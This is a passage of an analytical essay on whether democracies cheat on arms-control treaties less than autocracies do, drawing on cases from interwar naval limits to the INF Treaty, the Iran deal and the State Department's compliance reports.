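The cable is evidence that officials wanted to keep a difficult question away from legislators when legislators had most influence over the treaty, but it does not prove a breach. Britain was not yet a party when the conversation took place, and a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty only has to avoid defeating its object and purpose. Once Britain had joined, it could not help another state do what the convention forbids, but the convention also allows military cooperation with states outside it. Governments disagree about whether that cooperation can include hosting those states' weapons.

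Britain later reported that no foreign cluster munitions remained on its territory, though it had already planned their removal. Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who leaked the cable and hundreds of thousands of other documents, received a 35-year sentence and served about seven years.

### Which mechanisms worked

The press was good at exposing secret activity but poor at stopping it. It depended on insiders whose motives had little to do with the treaty. Junkers wanted compensation, and the former Phoebus director wanted revenge. A programme with satisfied contractors and employees might have stayed hidden longer.

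Legislatures did less. The Reichstag brought down a government but did not end its policy, and governments in India and Britain kept, or planned to keep, the important decision away from parliament. No court in these cases stopped a violation, and the German courts helped hide one. These cases contradict Dodge's suggestion that the separation of powers makes deliberate subversion nearly impossible, at least as a claim about democracies in general. She was writing about the United States, whose institutions are older and stronger than Weimar's.

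Foreign pressure had the clearest effects. Allied threats made Germany disarm further in the early 1920s, and new IAEA rules brought the South Korean experiments to light. Domestic openness could still help by giving foreign governments information, but only if they were willing to use it.

| Case and obligation | Who knew | Years to exposure | Who exposed it | Consequence for the policy | Consequence for the discloser |
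|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German army's work in the Soviet Union; Versailles arms limits | Army leaders, Wirth, Gessler, later Stresemann and others | About 5 (1921–1926) | Voigt and Scheidemann, with information from Junkers | Government fell; cooperation continued | Deputies called Scheidemann a traitor |
| German navy's secret fund; Versailles arms limits | Gessler and navy chiefs, though not of every project | About 4 (1923–1927) | Wenkel and a former Phoebus director; the treaty breach stayed largely hidden | Gessler and the navy chief resigned; spending rose under a new commission | Official pressure silenced Wenkel |
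| Secret German air units; Versailles ban on an air force | Armed forces, ministers and, in part, the budget committee | About 5 (1924–1929) | Kreiser and Ossietzky | Secret air training continued | 18-month sentences; Kreiser fled and Ossietzky served about seven months |
| India's test; promises of peaceful use to Canada and the United States | Gandhi, a few advisers and about 75 scientists and engineers | About 2 (1972–1974) | The Indian government | Canada ended nuclear assistance; no further test until 1998 | No leaker |
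| South Korea's laser experiments; duty to report to the IAEA | Scientists at a state institute; the government denied knowledge | About 4 (2000–2004) | The South Korean government, under new IAEA rules | IAEA criticism but no referral to the Security Council | No leaker |
| American cluster munitions at Diego Garcia; British duties under the cluster munitions convention, breach not established | British and American officials | About 1.5 (2009–2010) | Manning, through WikiLeaks and the Guardian | Britain reported the stocks gone, as already planned | 35-year sentence for the whole leak; about seven years served |

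## Democracies and autocracies under the same treaties

Weimar Germany, India and Britain had made different promises, so comparing their conduct reveals little about regime type. It is fairer to compare states with different regimes that accepted the same text. Six agreements make this possible: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The parties still differ in more than regime, because the same limit can hurt one state and barely affect another. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* calls drawing conclusions from agreements as varied as those between the world wars "a hazardous undertaking".

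### Naval limits, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty bound the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It limited battleships and aircraft carriers and held each cruiser to 10,000 tons, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

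Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Each navy reported its own ships' "standard displacement", meaning their weight fully equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A foreign naval attaché could count a cruiser's guns and estimate its length, but he could not weigh the ship to check the reported figure.

| Ships | Government when work began | Declared tonnage or limit | Estimated tonnage | Difference |
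|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Nachi and Atago classes (1920s) | Party cabinets with weak control of the navy | 10,000 | About 13,000 | +30% |
| Japan, Mogami class (1931) | Last months of party cabinets | 8,500 | About 11,000 | +29% |
| Italy, Zara class (1929–1931) | Fascist dictatorship | 10,000 | 11,300–11,500 | +13% to +15% |
| United States, carriers Lexington and Saratoga (1922) | Democracy | 33,000 | About 36,000 | +9% |
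| United States, Pensacola class (1926) | Democracy | 10,000 | 9,100 | −9% |

Hall (1982) writes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the first Japanese ships "reportedly" displaced some 3,000 tons more than declared. Other estimates are lower. For Italy, Navypedia puts the excess at about 1,500 tons and says the navy knew of it but still declared 10,000. Comando Supremo's *Background on Zara Class Cruisers* puts the Italian excess at 1,300 tons or more.

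The Mogami class is harder to judge. Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser* gives the reported and actual weights, but according to Military Wiki, the ships were at first extremely light to comply with the treaty, which caused faults the navy later had to correct. When British intelligence passed on the published figure, the Royal Navy's chief constructor replied that the Japanese must be lying or building their ships out of cardboard. Japan may have both understated the weight and built the ships too lightly.

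The American carriers are a case of disputed interpretation. The treaty let navies add 3,000 tons to existing capital ships for protection against air and submarine attack. The United States applied this clause to two unfinished battlecruisers that it was converting into carriers, and kept listing them at 33,000 tons. The clause was public, but it was far from obvious that new carriers were covered.

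Regime type does not explain Japan's oversized cruisers well. A short Hoover Institution essay lists Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union as the states that bent or broke the London limits of the 1930s, and all three were authoritarian by the middle of the decade. But Hall points out that all five powers had elected governments in 1921–1922, and that liberals who favoured civilian control of the armed forces dominated Japanese politics when the navy laid down the Nachi and Atago classes. It is unclear how much the cabinet knew. If the navy hid the excess tonnage from its own ministers, the case resembles the early Weimar violations.

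Each country's incentive to cheat explains more. Japan had accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep, and its navy resented this. Until the mid-1930s, Britain and the United States did not even build all the cruisers and smaller ships they were allowed, which Hall attributes to tight budgets, the hope of further reductions and the belief that no war was near. Their governments therefore had little reason to cheat. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, similarly concludes that arms control usually reflects a state's willingness to adjust its forces and does not create it.

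Violators also faced few consequences when they were exposed. In August 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia into Gibraltar for repairs, where British dockyard workers could see that the ship was far too heavy. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, they reported this to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome.

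Japan eventually withdrew openly, giving notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed two years later. Hall counts the giant battleship Yamato as already under construction by May 1936, when Tokyo denied rumours about it. Construction is usually dated to November 1937, after the limits had lapsed, which would make Yamato a well-kept secret but not a treaty violation.

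### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and of weapons designed to use them. It gave members nine months to destroy what they had or divert it to peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Between signing the convention and ratifying it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the weapons programme. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat.

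*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) traces American findings on Soviet and Russian compliance only. Ford was then a senior State Department official. In its first compliance report, in 1984, the United States accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

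President Nixon renounced US biological weapons in November 1969, before the convention existed, and extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. The CIA nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom in a Washington laboratory. CIA officers found the stock in 1975, and a Senate committee under Frank Church held public hearings on it that September. Nathan Gordon, the chemist responsible, testified that he had decided to keep the toxin without telling his superiors.

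In 1970 only Nixon's order covered the toxin, so the CIA disobeyed the president by keeping it but did not violate a treaty. The convention was in force by the time of the hearings, but it allowed nine months for destruction, until late December 1975. The CIA's stock therefore never clearly breached the convention, although it might have done so if nobody had investigated. The episode is evidence that a democratic government can fail to control its own secret services, and that a legislature can expose the failure, in this case after five years.

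Three later American projects raise a more serious question about compliance. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified. The factory had made only harmless microbes. Officials defended all three projects as ways to understand threats.

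The bomblet is the hardest of the projects to defend, because the convention allows germs and toxins for protective purposes but makes no such exception to its ban on weapons designed to deliver them. The United States answered that a model built to study a threat is not designed for hostile use. It had also left the projects out of its annual confidence-building declarations. That July the Bush administration had rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly because it might expose biodefence work and company secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) lists the rejection among the decisions that led some to question the American commitment to arms control.

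Of the six agreements, the convention gives the clearest support to the view that regime type matters. Neither superpower faced inspectors, yet the Soviet Union built an arsenal, while the United States is known to have kept only a few grams of toxin and run some questionable defensive projects. Different stakes cannot easily explain this, because Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a large nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union had one too. Soviet officials may have valued the weapons more because they suspected that the Americans were also cheating, which inspections could have tested. The Soviet military and scientific establishment also answered to no independent legislature, so it could keep growing long after an outsider would have questioned its purpose.

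### Missile defence

The ABM Treaty of 1972 severely limited defences against long-range missiles. To keep either side from preparing a nationwide defence, it required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space.

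Soviet planners apparently chose the radar's site largely because building farther north and east would have cost more. Koch and colleagues argued that the planners also expected the Americans to tolerate it. For six years after the radar was detected, the Soviet position did not change. It changed when Washington told Moscow that it would conclude no new agreement on strategic arms until the radar was gone. Ford recounts that Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, then admitted "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle the radar.

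Moscow also had complaints. The United States was openly replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both outside American territory, with far more capable ones on the same sites. Moscow called this a violation, but Washington said it was permitted modernisation.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Under the accepted reading, the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban on development and testing did not cover technologies invented after 1972, such as laser weapons. This would have allowed much more ambitious tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme.

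American institutions then did roughly what theories of executive constraint predict. Within days the administration promised to keep the programme within the older reading, although it still claimed a legal right to the new one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected Sofaer's conclusions in 1987, and Congress refused to fund tests that the older reading forbade. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition barring presidents from interpreting the treaty differently from how the Senate had understood it. The Clinton administration formally dropped the new reading in 1993.

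Congress could block the reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty because the Reagan administration had announced what it wanted. Congress had far less influence over withdrawal. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in June 2002 without a Senate vote. Members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on strategic weapons that had never entered into force.

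### Intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other and sent teams to watch the destruction. Ford describes some early compliance problems, which Moscow corrected without admitting any violation. A dispute over SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had passed to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany was also eventually settled.

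The right to inspect expired after 13 years, in May 2001. By American accounts, Russia had begun covert work on a banned cruise missile, the SSC-8, by about the mid-2000s and first flew it in 2008. In 2018 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the SSC-8 from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

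The United States raised the missile with Moscow in May 2013 and announced in 2014 that it had found a Russian violation. Public debate in the meantime was badly informed. In August 2013 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Don't blame Moscow* (2013) concluded from the public evidence that claims of a Russian violation "don't hold water". It was responding to press reports about a ballistic missile, but the 2014 finding concerned a cruise missile that outsiders had barely discussed.

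Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of several in return. The most plausible accusation concerned missile defence launchers in Romania, of a type that American warships use to fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers on land lacked the necessary equipment and software. After years of complaining about Russia's violation, it suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

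Both governments had the right to leave the treaty on six months' notice. According to Ford, Russia had openly wanted to end or change it since at least 2004. Cheating let Moscow have the missile while the United States remained bound, whereas withdrawal would have freed both. Any government that can keep such a secret has this reason to prefer cheating to withdrawal. An American administration would have found the secret harder to keep, since Congress funds missile programmes line by line and manufacturers advertise them. It also had less reason to cheat, because American aircraft and ships could already carry missiles of this range within reach of Russia.

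### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium in the form it used for enrichment. It also accepted closer inspection than almost any other country. Before the sanctions were lifted in January 2016, it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete.

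The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the nuclear deal's main limits. The exceptions came in 2016, when Iran twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, a reactor material, first by 0.9 tonnes and then by 0.1 tonnes. It corrected both overruns. The Trump administration itself certified Iranian compliance twice in 2017. Trump refused to do so again that October, on the stated ground that the benefits to Iran were out of proportion to its restraint. He left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions.

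Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. It then exceeded them in steps, most of which it announced:

- In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram limit and enriched uranium to about 4.5%.
- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20%, and in February it cut inspectors' access.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60%, a short technical step from the level usually preferred for weapons.
- By June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, it had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium by the IAEA's estimate.

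Iran, an autocracy with a history of secret nuclear work, was complying with the nuclear deal when the United States, a democracy, left it. Inspections and sanctions relief explain Iran's conduct well. While the deal worked, inspectors would probably have caught a breach at a declared plant, and Iran would have lost its sanctions relief. Once the United States had taken most of that relief away, Iran had much less to lose. Its later violations also had to be visible to be useful, because Tehran was using them to press European governments for compensation.

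The inspectors' findings applied only to the sites and materials they could check. They later found uranium traces at undeclared sites, most of which appeared to come from work before 2004, so the traces do not show that Iran cheated on the deal itself. They still explain why other governments hesitated to treat compliance at known plants as proof of good faith.

Regime type helps explain the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal. Trump campaigned against the deal, won an election and left, much as Gartzke and Gleditsch would predict. Leaving was easy because the deal was a political agreement that the Senate had never approved. Ratification probably wouldn't have stopped him, given how freely presidents left the ratified ABM and INF treaties.

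### Moscow with and without inspectors

In any comparison between countries, some other difference between them could explain the result. A sharper test is to compare one country's conduct under different inspection arrangements. Soviet conduct in the late 1980s under the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention allows this comparison, and Moscow's record under other limits adds further evidence.

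| Limit | Outside checks on the activity | Moscow's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | None beyond intelligence | Secret programme, admitted in 1992 |
| ABM Treaty rules on radars | Satellites | Built the Krasnoyarsk radar in plain view, then dismantled it under pressure |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | Resident and visiting inspectors | Destroyed 1,846 missiles |
| INF Treaty, after May 2001 | Satellites and other intelligence | Secretly developed a banned missile, by American accounts |
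| Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 | Inspectors, mainly at declared sites | Destroyed its declared stocks by 2017 but kept an undeclared programme, by American accounts |
| New START, 2011–2020 | Up to 18 inspections a year | Complied, by American accounts |

The United States is Russia's rival and has reasons to scrutinize Moscow's conduct more closely than its own, but that bias would not lead it to clear Russia of violating New START, as it did year after year. Ford observes that when New START took effect in 2011, Russia had already been working on the SSC-8 for several years. Russia was therefore complying with a treaty that had inspections while violating another whose inspections had expired, a pattern also seen in the Soviet Union under a different constitution and leader.

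The chemical weapons case shows that a treaty can have a large inspectorate and still leave room for a small secret programme. Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under international inspection, but in 2018 someone used a nerve agent of Russian design in an attempted murder in England. The US government blamed the Russian state and took the attack as evidence of an undeclared programme. Inspectors had secured compliance at the sites they visited, but these did not include every site that mattered.

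A rival explanation for the whole pattern is that Moscow may have broken treaties only when it no longer wanted them. The INF Treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so Moscow had a strong interest in preserving it. By the 2000s those missiles were long gone, and Russia complained that neighbours such as China could build the weapons it had given up. New START preserved an equality with the United States that Russia could not easily have afforded to maintain in an open arms race.

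The 2002 Moscow Treaty supports this explanation. It limited deployed strategic warheads and had no inspection system of its own, yet Ford counts it among the agreements Russia kept. The limits were close to what Russia could afford anyway, and inspection is evidently unnecessary when a state has no wish to exceed the limit. However, inspections under the older START treaty continued until 2009, which gave the Americans some view of the same forces.

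Ford argues that Moscow cheats when relations with Washington are tense and improves when they relax. This fits the Krasnoyarsk settlement and the SSC-8, but it fits two other cases poorly. In 2005, after the friendliest decade in the two countries' relations, American officials still judged that Russia maintained an offensive biological programme. Russia also complied with New START through the annexation of Crimea and years of sanctions. In both cases, whether inspectors were present predicts the outcome better than the state of relations does.

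The biological programme also continued after Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship and allowed competitive elections in 1989. If the American finding of 2005 was right, the violation lasted through Yeltsin's presidency, when Russia had a lively press and contested elections. Later American reports were less certain. Ford recounts that in its 2010 report the United States found no sign that current research had a forbidden purpose but could not tell whether Russia had met its obligations over the weapons it had inherited, and that in its 2020 report it still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed them or put them to peaceful use. Greater openness in national politics evidently did not extend to the closed military laboratories.

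It is harder to be sure that inspection caused the compliance, because governments tend to accept inspectors for limits they already mean to keep. In Coe and Vaynman's model, they sign only such agreements. The INF Treaty partly avoids this problem because its inspections ended on a date fixed in 1987, long before anyone in Moscow was planning the SSC-8. The violation followed within a few years of the inspections ending, but Russia's leader and security worries had also changed by then, so the sequence is only suggestive evidence that inspection mattered.

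The American record suggests that regime type may still matter when a treaty has no inspectors. Both superpowers kept the INF limits, which were inspected, but only the Soviet Union is known to have built a weapons programme under the biological convention, which was not. This fits the idea that inspection can substitute for domestic transparency. In the decision rule, inspectors raise d for every country, but d starts higher in an open society and falls less when they leave. The evidence comes mostly from one pair of countries and one uninspected treaty, and elected governments can also preside over false declarations, as they did with the interwar cruisers.

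### Is open withdrawal a lesser wrong?

American governments mostly escaped these limits by withdrawing from the treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that the United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties when it judged that they no longer served its security. If a government that wants a forbidden weapon can either build it secretly or withdraw, a democracy's clean record on cheating may partly reflect a preference for withdrawal. The value of that record to other states depends on how much better withdrawal is for them than secret cheating.

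In 2025 five European democracies (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave the 1997 convention that bans the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. The United States never joined either. The five parliaments debated the decision in public, and Finland's approved it by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February.

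These five states had belonged to the convention for 13 to 23 years. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining, and nobody has shown that any of the five kept a secret stock for combat. Each gave six months' notice of withdrawal and remained bound during that time, so neighbours, aid agencies and arms suppliers had advance warning.

Notice of withdrawal gives a rival time to respond. Suppose a state needs three years to build a forbidden weapon and its rival needs three years to prepare an answer. If the state works in secret and the rival finds out after six years, the rival is ready in year nine, six years after the weapon was finished. If the state instead announces its withdrawal and waits six months before starting work, the rival can be ready six months before the weapon is.

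Preparation weakens this advantage. If the state has lawfully completed two and a half years of the work before it leaves, it needs only six months more, and its rival is then two years behind. A notice period protects the other parties only if it is long compared with the time needed to finish the work. The United States tested a missile just sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, although it had said in 2017 that it was starting research the treaty allowed.

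Withdrawal also leaves the remaining members better informed than cheating does. They know who is bound, can reconsider their own position, and do not have to suspect everyone else. Cheating damages confidence in states that are complying, which is how Dothan's contagion starts. A state that uses a treaty right to leave also breaks no promise, because the other parties accepted that right when they signed.

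Critics of open withdrawal argue that a commitment a state drops when it becomes inconvenient was never worth much. The International Committee of the Red Cross and other opponents of the European withdrawals objected that the mine ban exists to protect civilians in war, so states that leave when war seems more likely give up the protection when it might be needed. Open withdrawal can also make a weapon respectable again. A secret violator must still profess support for the rule, and it usually has to keep its forces small or untrained to avoid discovery, although the Soviet biological programme was neither small nor untrained.

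The chance of exit adds up over time. If a party has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the agreement has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The United States did better than this with the older treaties, staying in the ABM Treaty for almost 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31. The Iran deal had been in operation for 28 months when Trump left it.

Some governments have tried to suspend their participation in a treaty without withdrawing from it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, stopping inspections and data exchanges but saying it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for it, and then withheld its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026. Ukraine, which is at war but more democratic than Russia, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine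 Ban Convention. The convention does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is in an armed conflict, and several members objected that suspension was not allowed either. In both cases, the other parties at least knew which duties the government had stopped performing.

A state can also cheat on a treaty and then withdraw, which can hide what it gained by cheating. North Korea broke the NPT in secret, then left with the knowledge and material it had gained. Giving notice does not undo years of deception, so the better question about any withdrawal is whether the state was complying when it gave notice. The five European states apparently were, and the United States very likely was when it left the ABM Treaty.

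Withdrawal does least harm when the other parties can recover what they gave up. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia and the United States could both build missiles again. Iran was in a weaker position when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, because it had already shipped out its uranium and disabled a reactor in exchange for sanctions relief that the United States could end with one decision. Iran rebuilt its uranium stock, but a state that had surrendered finished weapons or a whole industry might not have been able to recover them. Its partner's open withdrawal could harm such a state as much as a secret breach, so it would have good reason to ask for its benefits in advance or to give up its capabilities only in stages.

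## Whether the record shows who cheats or who is caught

Historians can count only the violations that somebody discovered, and a breach that stays secret looks like compliance. The chance of discovery differs between states, because reporters and legislators expose some governments more than others and intelligence services watch rivals more closely than friends. A gap between democracies and autocracies in known violations could therefore come from a difference in cheating, a difference in exposure, or both.

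### How exposure distorts the count

Suppose that 10% of democracies and 10% of autocracies cheat, but that 80% of the democratic breaches are discovered and only 30% of the autocratic ones. Observers will see violations by 8% of democracies and 3% of autocracies. Democracies will appear to cheat more than twice as often, although they are only worse at hiding it. If observers instead saw equal rates in both groups, with the same chances of discovery, autocracies would be cheating more than twice as often.

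This example takes no account of who is watching from outside. If internal channels (the press, legislatures and leaks) and foreign ones (inspectors and intelligence services) work independently, the detection probability is

d = 1 − (1 − internal)(1 − foreign).

The table applies this to four kinds of state, as seen by a government that spies mainly on its rivals. The numbers are illustrative.

| State | Internal | Foreign | d | Violations seen if 10% cheat |
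|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ally | 0.5 | 0.1 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Closed rival | 0.1 | 0.6 | 64% | 6.4% |
| Open rival | 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% | 8.0% |
| Closed ally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% | 1.9% |

The bias is now reversed, so closed rivals appear to cheat slightly more than open allies, although both cheat equally often. Even if the channels overlapped completely, so that the weaker one added nothing, d would be 50% for the open ally and 60% for the closed rival.

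Comparing only allies gives the opposite impression, because open allies appear to cheat almost three times as often as closed ones. Researchers should therefore compare democracies with autocracies separately among allies and among rivals. The comparison among rivals is hard to make with American evidence because the United States has had few democratic rivals.

Allies can also come under close scrutiny. The United States caught both South Korea and Taiwan, partly because a patron has unusual access to a state that depends on it. In Taiwan, the CIA had recruited the deputy head of the institute that did the nuclear work.

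A bias of this size cannot by itself explain why all the known weapons programmes under the NPT belonged to autocracies. If democracies and autocracies had cheated equally often, detection rates of 55% and 64% would have exposed both about equally often, and we would expect some of the known programmes to belong to democracies.

Imperfect detection makes the democracies' clean record less informative. With no known violations among ten comparable democracies, the upper bound on the rate of cheating is about 26% if every violation is detected. If only 55% are detected, the bound rises to about 47% (26% divided by 0.55).

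### The State Department's compliance reports

Much of the public evidence about cheating comes from the U.S. government. The U.S. Code's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the president to report to Congress every year on whether states, including the United States, are keeping their arms control agreements. The State Department writes the report in consultation with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree to it.

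The State Department's 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers conduct in 2024. It uses "violation" when the department has determined that a state broke a binding agreement, and "compliance concern" when the department has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. A researcher who counted both as cheating would get a longer and much less reliable list.

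Nine foreign states have their own sections: Armenia, Burma, China, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Uzbekistan. Only Armenia comes close to democracy. But several of the nine are also American rivals, and autocracies friendly to Washington, such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt, have no section, so the list cannot show whether autocracies cheat more or rivals attract more scrutiny.

A state can also be listed because it is opaque. The department found that the evidence did not support concluding that Burma had violated the NPT in 2024, but remained concerned about Burma's lack of transparency over past nuclear work. The department was preparing to resolve the matter with a future civilian government, which suggests it expected a change of regime to bring better information.

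The department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. It writes that when another government formally raises a legitimate concern, the United States reviews the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance", wording that suggests the result is assumed in advance. The department accepts that the United States withheld data and notifications required by New START, withheld missile test data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but it classes all this as lawful countermeasures against earlier Russian violations. That may well be right in law, but the department was judging its own government's conduct.

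The scope of the reports changes too. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 2018 edition profiled only Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the 2019 edition added other countries. A count of suspected states would therefore have jumped in 2019 even if no country had changed its biological work. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, similarly found charges in the 2020 summary that were absent a year earlier.

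Politics may also influence American findings of violations. Ford attributed their rise at tense times to Moscow's behaviour, but American officials may also look harder, or accuse more readily, when relations are bad. The findings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, although Washington repeatedly cleared Russia under New START, which counts against a simple political bias.

### Secret evidence and a disputed nuclear test

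The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises the 2020 edition for making serious charges with little public evidence. The State Department wrote that Russia had conducted experiments that released nuclear energy, but also that it did not know how many, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. These statements could both be true, because the first gave no date. On China, the department wrote only that it could not rule out activities inconsistent with Beijing's moratorium on testing. It put the details of both cases in a classified annex.

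The federation also argued that the department was lenient about American conduct. The department devoted a long section of the edition to pledges about shorter-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow had made in 1991 and 1992, and accused Russia of breaking one of them. It did not mention that a planned American sea-launched nuclear missile would conflict with the American pledge. It also spent seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities without mentioning the 2015 deal that the United States had left. The federation accepted that Russia had probably violated the INF Treaty, but concluded that the administration was using the report to justify abandoning treaties.

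The department replies that it publishes as much as it can without including classified information. This is a reasonable defence, because publishing an intercepted call or a satellite's exact capabilities would help violators hide. But outsiders must then decide how far to trust the department, and past cases give reasons for both trust and doubt. The United States later published details that supported its charge about Russia's banned missile, but its secret intelligence on Iraq described weapons that did not exist.

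The accusation that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon shows how hard it can be to judge such claims. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large cavern to muffle the seismic signal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

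Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, reported that Rob Floyd, head of the organisation that monitors the test ban, said its sensors had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. He added that later analysis had not changed this. But the sensors reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more, so the alleged test could have been too small for them to detect.

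Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near the Chinese test site, and that the signals looked more like a single explosion than an earthquake or mining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He added that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. China denied the test and called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing. By October 2026, nobody had independently confirmed the claim and the seismic data remained inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

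The case should therefore count as a suspicion. A confirmed test would break China's declared moratorium, but it would not strictly be a covert violation, because the treaty has not entered into force. Until it does, the parties also cannot demand the short-notice inspections it provides for, which makes the question harder to settle.

The public accusation came more than five years after the alleged test, and a former American official told Hansler and Atwood that the government had declassified the information. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the April 2025 compliance report did not mention the test. A dataset built from the public reports would record when Washington chose to make an accusation public, which may be years after it first suspected a breach.

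### What inspectors can find in a closed state

International inspectors can correct some of this bias because they visit states regardless of their relations with Washington. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Kimberly Peh and Soul Park argue that scholars should judge the NPT by whether it exposes violators as well as by whether it stops them. They divide detection into three steps. Screening identifies which states pose a risk, for example because they refuse to join the treaty. Monitoring collects data on their nuclear material and facilities, and verification investigates inconsistencies.

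They test the argument by tracing how inspectors uncovered North Korea's violations up to its withdrawal in 2003. North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The IAEA inspected six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples from the equipment. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so their ratio in a sample indicates when North Korea extracted the plutonium. The samples pointed to three rounds of extraction between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

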